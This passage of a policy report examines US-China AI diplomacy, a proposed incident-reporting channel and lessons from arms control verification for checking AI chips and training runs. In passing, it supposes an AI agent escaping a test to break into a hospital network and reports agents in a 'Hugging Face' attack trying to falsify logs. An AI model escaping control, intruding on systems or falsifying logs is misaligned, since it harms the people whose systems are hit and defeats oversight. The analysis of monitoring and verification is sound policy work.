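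| Arrangement | Who reports to whom | What they report | Binding? | Outside checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Nobody | Nothing specific | No | No |
| Seoul company commitments | Companies to the public, and to home governments and others they trust | Safety frameworks | No | No |
| G7 framework | Companies to the OECD, which publishes the reports | Risk management practices | No | No |
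| Network of institutes | Institutes to one another | Testing methods and some results | No | Institutes run the tests themselves |
| Council of Europe treaty | Parties to one another | Steps taken under the treaty, and risks "as appropriate" | Yes, for parties | No inspections |
| UN panel and dialogue | The panel to UN members | Summaries of existing research | No | No |

### American opposition to international rules

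The Trump administration objects to international AI governance in principle. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. That September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of the scientific panel, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States still attended the Global Dialogue, though only at working level, according to Brookings.

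China takes almost the opposite position. Its foreign ministry wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI and describes talks with Washington as one useful route among several, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This position carries little risk for China because no UN body can currently ask it to declare a training run.

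American officials have objected mainly to giving an outside body authority over American companies. Two governments could exchange information without such a body, which may explain why an administration so hostile to global governance was willing to negotiate with Beijing.

### From Geneva to New York

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, which Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to at a summit the previous November. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the two sides had a "candid and constructive discussion" of their approaches to safety. The Americans also raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. China said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Neither government announced that it had disclosed, or would disclose,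 anything about a model.

*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) calls the results of the Geneva talks modest. Six months after the talks, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). That agreement concerns how a state uses AI and does not oblige either country to show the other how its nuclear forces work.

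In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi revived the idea of a dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold the talks (Zhu, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, 2026). Both governments were worried about criminals and terrorists misusing the technology, the South China Morning Post reported (*China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026).

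US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in. Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* (2026) reports that they discussed a system for reporting AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The talks were the first official ones between the two countries devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office, according to Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*.

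Bessent and He also lead their countries' trade talks, and China's commerce ministry says the AI dialogue is part of the same process, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This helps because the two men meet often and have direct access to their presidents. But a tariff dispute could delay talks about runaway AI agents, and neither man's staff specialises in testing models.

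### The September texts

Both governments published the results of Xi's state visit to Washington on 25 and 26 September. Their statements on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes in full, are each only three sentences long. Both promise a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The differences are small:

- The White House said that the two countries had "established" the dialogue. China's State Council said that they had agreed on its establishment.
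- The American text put the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026".
- The White House wrote of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and China wrote of AI.

The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry responded that it valued the American position and respected the American wording, according to Zaobao, but it continued to write "AI".

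Both texts have the same gaps, which matter more than these differences. Neither defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or names an office to send or receive warnings. Neither mentions training runs, chips or test results. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear what kind of notification each side would give the other.

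The day after the visit, Trump said the United States did not want to combine its AI development with China's and wished to keep its lead, Zaobao reports. Chris McGuire, the former American official quoted earlier, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow, VOA reports.

### Bessent's plans for November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also spoke of keeping humans in command of the technology and of a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents.

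He was describing a plan, and no exchange of testing practices had yet happened. Testing practices also reveal much less than test results do. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi's call for closer coordination and human control but does not mention the incident channel or an exchange of testing practices.

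Trump told the same summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed care. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* presents the two leaders as disagreeing over how to govern AI, which is a fair description of their speeches.

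In private, or soon afterwards, Trump seems to have been more flexible. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he said both leaders wanted regulations. On 20 November he told reporters in Washington that "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply.

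Trump may see no contradiction, since rules that he and Xi make together would not put an international body in charge of American companies. But he also rejected "anything to control" AI in his speech, and no one has published the guardrails, so we can't yet tell whether they include any disclosure.

On the same day, Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes beyond the 2024 nuclear agreement, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the meeting. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

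### Did the November round take place?

The two governments had scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The Shenzhen summit evidently was not that session, because Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (24 November 2026) still described the session as upcoming. It is unclear whether the negotiators met on the 27th and, if they did, whether they settled anything about the channel.

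As of 4 December, Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects them to address tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce, which would leave less time for AI.

### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. The US government can warn China only if the company notices the breach and tells federal officials. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about two months to notice. No general federal law requires companies to tell the federal government, and California's incident reports go to a state office.

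Beijing might well find out first, since Chinese rules require the hospital to report serious damage within hours. Beijing would then ask Washington whether the agent was American before Washington had sent any warning. American officials could answer only if they could quickly find out whose agent it was. Domestic reporting therefore matters in both countries.

The two governments also need to agree on what triggers a message. Paul Triolo, the consultant quoted in the previous section, suggested to VOA that an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. The hospital break-in would meet that test immediately. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts a hospital down. Under that standard, American officials could stay silent while the agent was only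 looking around. A low threshold gives more time to stop an agent, but it also produces more messages, many of them about trivial cases that officials might learn to ignore.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to report an accident, and perhaps an attack by criminals, but it is very unlikely to use the channel to report its own hacking.

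Someone must answer at any hour, understand the technical details and know whom to alert. Triolo thinks each side would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at an existing safety institute or a new regulator. Sisson says word should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Stephen Wu, an investor who commented for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks the main open questions include who sits at each end and what counts as an incident.

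The warning itself can be dangerous. To help the hospital, American officials might have to reveal which passwords the agent stole and which software flaw it used. If other computers still have that flaw, China's hackers could use it too. China would face the same risk in warning the United States, and its rules already stop companies from passing unpublished flaws to most foreigners. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well it protects such information. The governments could agree to use the information only to contain an incident, but neither could be sure the other was keeping the promise.

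Finally, the recipient has to believe the message. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered an attack could falsely claim that an agent had escaped. Logs from the developer might support an honest account, though agents in the Hugging Face attack reportedly tried to falsify logs.

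### Incident warnings and notice of training

An incident channel would reveal very little about training. If the developer in the earlier example completed its run of 1e26 FLOP without an incident, Washington would send no message about it, and Beijing would not learn from the channel when the run took place, how large it was, or what the new model could do. Even after an accident, Washington could describe the agent's behaviour without saying how the model was trained.

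Governments also have a stronger incentive to report an escaped agent than to announce a training run. If a government reports an escape, the other side may help stop the agent and is less likely to retaliate. Announcing a training run mostly helps a rival with its planning, unless the rival gives similar notice in return.

The absence of a notice is also easier to interpret under a duty to announce every training run above a compute threshold than under a duty to report incidents. A large run without a notice would be a clear violation, if anyone discovered it. A year without incident reports could mean that nothing went wrong, that a developer missed an intrusion, or that officials decided an incident did not meet the reporting threshold, and the other government would find it hard to tell which.

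## When have states accepted declarations and inspections of weapons?

Rival states have let inspectors count each other's missiles, and almost every country has opened its chemical industry to inspection. States have usually accepted inspections when inspectors could answer a narrow question without learning much else. The main failure is biological weapons, which a 1972 treaty bans. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, and the treaty still has no inspectors.

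### Why inspection can be dangerous

Arms races are expensive, so rivals would often both gain from an agreement to limit their weapons, but they seldom make one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the risk that inspectors who can find a hidden missile may also learn how to attack the base or how weak its defences are. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

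Their model has two states. One may arm in secret, and the other may respond by building up its own forces or going to war, both of which are costly. In a deal, the first state refrains from arming and gets a better settlement of their disputes in return. The deal lasts only if neither state would gain by breaking it, which produces two requirements:

- **Transparency:** the chance of detecting secret arming must be high enough that cheating does not pay. It has to be higher if the state could arm quickly or would gain a lot by doing so.
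- **Security:** inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the deal.

The inspected state's refusal therefore comes from a problem with the other side, which cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns.

Spies and satellites can sometimes detect cheating well enough on their own, which lets states make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise, states need an open deal, with inspectors or other cooperation. That requires a level of access that exposes cheating without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, states would always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was. This result assumes that enough access can always expose cheating, which American officials have denied for biological weapons.

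### A numerical illustration

This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the model by treating exposure as a direct loss to the inspected state. Suppose the state gets 10 from a deal if it complies, 20 if it cheats undetected, and 0 if inspectors catch it cheating and the deal collapses. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth 20 × (1 − p) on average, so it stops being better than complying once p reaches 50%.

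Closer inspection also exposes more secrets, whether or not the state cheats. In country X, most of the relevant sites are civilian factories, and the harm from exposure is 12 × p. In country Y, they are next to other military secrets, and the harm is 30 × p. Each country accepts inspections only if the harm is less than the 10 it gains from the deal.

| Chance of detection | Value of cheating | Harm to X | Harm to Y | Result |
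|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14 | 3.6 | 9 | Both accept, but cheating pays |
| 60% | 8 | 7.2 | 18 | X accepts and has no reason to cheat; Y refuses |
| 90% | 2 | 10.8 | 27 | Both refuse |

Inspections with a detection chance between 50% and about 83% would work for X. Y accepts no detection chance above about 33%, which is too low to deter cheating, so no level of inspection would work for Y.

Y's position could improve in two ways. If satellites alone caught half of all cheating, the states would not need inspectors. If better procedures cut the harm to 15 × p, Y would accept a detection chance of up to 67%, and a deal would be possible.

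### The historical evidence

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to find out quickly about any new one. Limits on armies and air forces were harder to check because civilian aircraft could become bombers and conscription produced trained reserves. Those limits would have needed inspectors, whom Britain resisted partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

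Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct United Nations inspectors. The most disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 if inspections had not endangered the regime. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, since many in Washington also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons.

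During the Cold War, talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made fixed missile silos easy to count. Intermediate-range missiles were smaller and moved on trucks, so satellites were not enough. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them at its own plants. The 1987 treaty used narrower methods. At one Soviet factory, for example, a sensor checked whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

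The 1987 treaty is also hard to interpret because Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, wanted an agreement, and a leader who wants one may judge the same inspections less dangerous. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet leadership decided that the military was mostly hiding its own incompetence. That judgment could have helped produce the deal, or the leadership could have reached it because it wanted a deal. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, asks why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to enforce a deal.

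The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure does not measure how much of that spending resulted from fear of inspections.

### New START

The United States and Russia signed the New START treaty in April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how the two sides checked the warhead limit:

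1. Twice a year, each side declared its total number of deployed warheads and how many were on missiles at each base.
2. Between these declarations, it notified the other of changes, such as a missile going into storage.
3. When inspectors arrived at a missile or submarine base, the host declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors picked one missile and counted.

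The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Inspectors could check up to ten missiles a year this way and carry out eight inspections of other kinds. In the first year, each side used all 18 inspections, and the two exchanged 1,800 notifications, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

Even a small sample of ten missiles can deter large-scale cheating. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than the host had declared, ten random checks would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one of them. If only one missile in a hundred did, the chance would fall to about 10%.

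The treaty required little change from Russia at first. In the first exchange of data, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads, already below the future limit, while the United States declared 1,800, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*.

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States then withheld its own. Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Vladimir Putin would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and arms control talks included Britain and France. He also complained that the West wanted to inspect air bases that Ukraine had attacked with Western help.

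His complaint about the air bases fits Coe and Vaynman's argument well, because Russia had more reason to fear inspectors from a country that was arming its enemy. His conditions suggest that he also wanted to use the treaty as leverage, which their model does not address.

The United States knew less about Russia's arsenal after it lost inspections. The State Department still had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Satellites and other intelligence could apparently rule out a large violation but not a small one.

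In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits on nuclear weapons for a year after the treaty expired, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an agreement. Later that month a senior American official said he knew of no informal deal to keep the limits, RFE/RL reported.

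### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration against their own measurements. They use seals and cameras to track material between visits. They look for the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

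Until 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked material that states had declared. Its inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq also had an undeclared programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, housed partly in other buildings at the same site.

Governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency more information and access through the Additional Protocol of 1997. Under the protocol, a state also declares its uranium mines, its production of centrifuge parts and any nuclear research that does not involve nuclear material. Inspectors can visit other places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for buildings on a site they are already visiting. They can also take swabs, which may reveal traces of enriched uranium long after enrichment has ended.

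More than 140 states have brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force, but it is voluntary. Brazil has not signed, partly to protect its enrichment technology. In 2004 Brazil put screens around its centrifuges, and the IAEA eventually accepted an arrangement that let inspectors check the pipes and the flow of uranium without seeing the whole machines.

The non-proliferation treaty does not require its five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States, Russia and China, to accept safeguards. The United States has voluntarily offered its civilian facilities for inspection, but can exclude activities for national security reasons. The treaty is good evidence that many states will accept inspection in exchange for civilian nuclear technology and assurance about their neighbours, but weaker evidence about what a major power will accept.

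Iran's experience shows why a weaker state may also hesitate to accept inspections. The 2015 nuclear deal let inspectors closely monitor Iran's reactors and centrifuge plants but gave them no easy access to military bases, where they might have learned things useful for bombing those bases, as Coe and Vaynman point out. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and Iranian officials accused the agency of helping the attackers. No public evidence shows that inspectors' data guided the bombing, but other governments that host inspectors may still have noticed the accusation.

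### The chemical industry's bargain

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans chemical weapons, but many chemicals used to make them also have ordinary uses. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, gives the example of a solvent in ballpoint pen ink that a chemist can turn into mustard agent in one step. The United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants.

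The convention deals with this by setting thresholds according to how dangerous a chemical is and how widely industry uses it. The table gives the rules for routine inspections as the study described them.

| Type of chemical | Annual report above | Inspection above | Notice | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons agents and their final ingredients | 100 g | 10 kg | 24 hours | Set for each site |
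| Other possible agents and key ingredients | 1 kg to 1 tonne | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Old agents and ingredients with large commercial uses | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 30 or 200 tonnes, depending on type | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in that state. No government is publicly known to have done so.

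Managed access protects trade secrets during an inspection by letting the host shield those unrelated to what the inspectors are checking. The inspectors and the host first negotiate where the team may go and what it may do there. A company can cover sensitive equipment, for example, but the host must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. When testing a sample, inspectors can set their instrument to report only chemicals on the treaty's lists, so it does not reveal the company's recipe.

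American chemical companies had helped defeat an earlier ban, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, in the Senate, but by 1978 their main trade association supported a new one. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the companies no longer made chemical weapons, wanted to influence the text, and would have faced terrible publicity for opposing a ban after the controversies over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam. They asked for protection of confidential data, limits on inspections and a simple way to claim compensation if inspectors leaked secrets.

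In June 1991 the chemical industry went further and asked negotiators to extend random inspections to all plants worldwide that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients. This would have spread the burden beyond Western companies and made it harder to hide production in an ordinary plant. The US government liked the idea at first, but it was more worried about routine inspections than the companies were, and it later pushed for a narrower rule to keep inspectors away from sensitive military sites.

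The Chemical Weapons Convention now has 193 members, and in 2023 inspectors confirmed that members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. The record on undeclared weapons is worse. Syria joined in 2013 but kept some of its chemical weapons capability and used sarin again in 2017. In 2018 a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union poisoned a former Russian spy in England, months after Russia had finished destroying its declared stocks. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

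According to the Acronym Institute, the United States still had not submitted its industrial declaration in 1999, which violated the treaty and left inspectors with too little to do. The U.S. law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and it bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad.

### The missing inspectors in biology

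The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. Many governments thought such weapons had little military use, and the United States had already given up its own. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme in secret. Much of it was run by Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

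British and American teams visited suspected Soviet sites from 1991, but their hosts kept them out of important areas. One of the Russians' return visits, to a Pfizer plant in Indiana in 1994, went badly and left American drug companies more suspicious of international inspections. The visits had ended by 1996.

Meanwhile, members of the convention were negotiating a protocol to add verification. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the draft's main parts were declarations of facilities that could be misused, routine visits to declared sites, and short-notice investigations of suspected violations. By July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks supported using the chairman's text as the basis for a decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*.

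The United States then rejected the protocol. Mahley (2001) gave the American reasons in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*. The most important was the number of sites. He said the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant facilities, and the list changed often. Declarations would cover an almost random selection of facilities, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those, mostly in countries unlikely to have a weapons programme. He said even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information. Visits would also endanger trade secrets and American research on defence against biological attack.

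Supporters of the protocol had a good reply to part of this. According to the Arms Control Association, Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director, argued that a government would ideally hide a weapons programme inside a commercial plant, where its purchases would look normal. If inspectors might visit that plant, the government would have to move the work to a secret site, which is riskier and harder to run. On this view, visits could be useful even if they never found a weapon. The Soviet use of Biopreparat supports his point about commercial cover, but his argument depends on inspectors recognising suspicious work, which Mahley doubted they could do.

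The protocol might have failed even if the United States had not rejected it. Some governments wanted members to abolish their separate export controls on biological technology, a demand the United States and its allies would not accept. The United States later proposed measures of its own, such as national laws against biological weapons, but these left out the protocol's declarations, routine visits and international inspection body.

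### Why did chemistry and biology end differently?

The drug industry accepted some disclosure. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, August 2000) described where the main American drug industry association and the Federation of American Scientists agreed. Both accepted annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations, and both wanted managed access, in which the manager of each private site would decide what inspectors could see. The scientists thought that visits without any accusation were essential, but the companies opposed them.

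| Question | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What did American companies accept? | Declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections | Declarations and investigations of suspected violations |
| What did they oppose? | Weak protection of trade secrets and an uneven burden | Visits without evidence of a violation |
| Could inspectors identify the relevant sites? | Often, from their equipment and the scale of production | Much less easily |
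| What did Washington want to hide? | Sensitive military sites | Research on biological defence |
| Result | Treaty in force since 1997 | US rejection in 2001 |

Drug companies had more to lose from a visit. A single strain of bacteria could represent a large part of a company's investment, and an inspector might learn valuable information just by seeing how a plant arranged its equipment. The companies also feared for their reputations. Seachrist, a trade reporter, described their objection to "clarification visits", which inspectors would make when they had questions about a declaration. Something as trivial as the wrong number of fermenters could trigger a visit, and newspapers might treat the visit as an accusation. Companies would then have an incentive to declare as little as possible.

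The companies also doubted that routine visits would catch anyone, since a plant with advance notice could flush its pipes with bleach. Their objection was partly self-interested, but it was technically serious. A biological weapons programme could use much the same equipment as a vaccine factory, whereas large-scale production of chemical weapons needs equipment that can handle toxic and corrosive materials, so an undeclared plant with such equipment would look suspicious.

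Industry's demands may have made the protocol safer for companies but less useful. Each protection that negotiators added reduced what inspectors could see, which allowed American officials to argue that the inspections would not work. In the numerical illustration, this is like reducing both the harm from exposure and the chance of detection, which does not help if detection is already too unlikely to deter cheating.

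The drug companies were not solely to blame for the outcome. The Defense Department and the CIA also had secrets to protect. Weeks after Mahley's speech, the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, including a CIA test of a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The United States had less to hide about chemical weapons because it had committed in 1991 to destroying all of its own. Even so, the Office of Technology Assessment found that protecting military and intelligence secrets had been a much greater problem in the chemical talks than protecting commercial ones.

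### Conditions that recur

The successful cases differ in many ways, but several conditions appear repeatedly:

- Inspectors checked things they could count or measure, such as missiles, kilograms of uranium or tonnes of chemicals.
- The host could hide other secrets, for example by covering warheads or putting screens around centrifuges.
- States received something in return, such as the same information about a rival or easier access to technology and trade.
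- Intelligence from outside helped to detect large violations, so inspectors did not have to find everything.

In the original Biological Weapons Convention, states accepted a ban that they had almost no way of checking. Coe and Vaynman's model would predict no such deal if cheating was tempting. States may have accepted the ban because they had a low opinion of biological weapons in 1972, and a state has little reason to cheat for a weapon it considers useless. The Soviet leaders, however, evidently valued these weapons more than others did.

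Some other states accepted inspections because they were forced to. Germany accepted close supervision of its armed forces after losing the First World War, and Iraq admitted inspectors after its defeat in 1991. Neither considered the exposure acceptable, and both obstructed the inspectors. These cases therefore provide little evidence of what a major power would accept by choice.

The end of New START is harder to classify because the treaty's procedures had worked for years and Russia did not claim that the procedures themselves had become too intrusive. The war in Ukraine had worsened relations between Russia and the United States. A state that accepts inspections in a calm period may therefore withdraw consent when relations worsen, which is also when the other side most wants to know what it is doing.

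## How do software and computing power differ from weapons?

AI chips resemble nuclear material in ways that help inspectors. Both are physical, few producers can make them, and a dangerous project needs large quantities of either. A trained model is a computer file, and most methods that inspectors use on missiles or uranium do not work on files. States can therefore check declarations about chips far more easily than declarations about models. However, the number of chips a dangerous project needs is falling, so this advantage is temporary.

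### Copying and counting

Under a missile treaty, a state can cut up 100 missiles in front of inspectors, and the other side then knows that 100 fewer exist. Deleting a model in front of inspectors would not prove that it was gone, because the developer could have kept a copy. At one byte per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. This makes disclosure about models harder to rely on, because even if a state truthfully declares that a model exists, nobody can check how many copies there are or who has them.

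Chips are much harder to make in secret than copies of software. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count nearly every new chip. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. This makes disclosure about chips easier to check than disclosure about many weapons.

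Chips resemble nuclear material less once they are in use. Swabs can reveal past uranium enrichment, but a chip used for three months on an undeclared training run looks the same as one used to recommend films, and its working memory empties when the power goes off. The number of chips a dangerous project needs also depends on how skilfully people use them, whereas the amount of uranium a bomb needs depends on unchanging physics.

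### What can outsiders see?

The developer in the earlier example needed 30,000 chips for 96 days. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because the servers, network and cooling also need electricity. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip the site would draw 42 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes. This would be a small part of the world's AI capacity, which used over 10,000 megawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

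The electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment reveals a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which the researcher Joshua Clymer used software to look for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site has cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, which is unusual for a building of its size. At 1 megawatt the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel, and at 0.1 megawatts everything fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

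The 42-megawatt site is well above this limit, so its visibility makes disclosure easier to check, roughly as the visibility of fixed missile silos did in the 1970s. But a satellite can't show whether the computers inside are training a model, answering customers' questions or mining cryptocurrency. American energy officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. Models have no physical appearance, so outsiders learn of one only when somebody uses it, publishes it or talks about it.

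### How often must inspectors look?

A larger site is easier to see but finishes a training run sooner. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. A site that size could run about 676,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. It would complete the 1e26 FLOP run in 4.3 days instead of 96, at the same 40% utilisation. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the real time could be shorter, though a developer may not want to give a whole site to one run.

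If inspectors came once a month on a random day, they would be certain to visit during the 96-day run, but their chance of visiting during the 4.3-day run would be about 14%. Weekly visits would raise that chance to 61%, but a host that knew the dates in advance could train between visits. Under New START, 18 inspections a year were useful because a missile with too many warheads would probably still have them when the inspectors arrived, whereas a short training run could already be over.

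Inspectors would therefore need instruments that record continuously, or records that the host cannot alter. The short run is also a problem for advance notice, because the European Commission gives developers two weeks to notify it, and a developer with a site this large could decide on a run, start it and finish it in that time.

Counting the chips is less urgent. No one could secretly move 676,000 of them in a weekend, so a visit every few months might be enough to check a declaration of capacity. Inspectors could use the chip count to calculate the most computation the site could perform. At 40% utilisation, this site could complete about 85 runs of 1e26 FLOP in a year, but that upper limit is not very informative.

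### Civil and military use

States have often agreed to limit weapons whose technology also has peaceful uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why they managed this for some technologies and not for others. Its argument explains why the arms control model in the previous section, which Vaynman co-authored, has a tension between detecting cheating and exposing secrets.

The first factor is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civil use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely. The second factor is integration, or how widely and cheaply the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors checking one thing will also see many others. The table gives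 examples of each combination.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and satellites since 1970: no agreements |

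Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". They studied 24 weapon technologies and found only one agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

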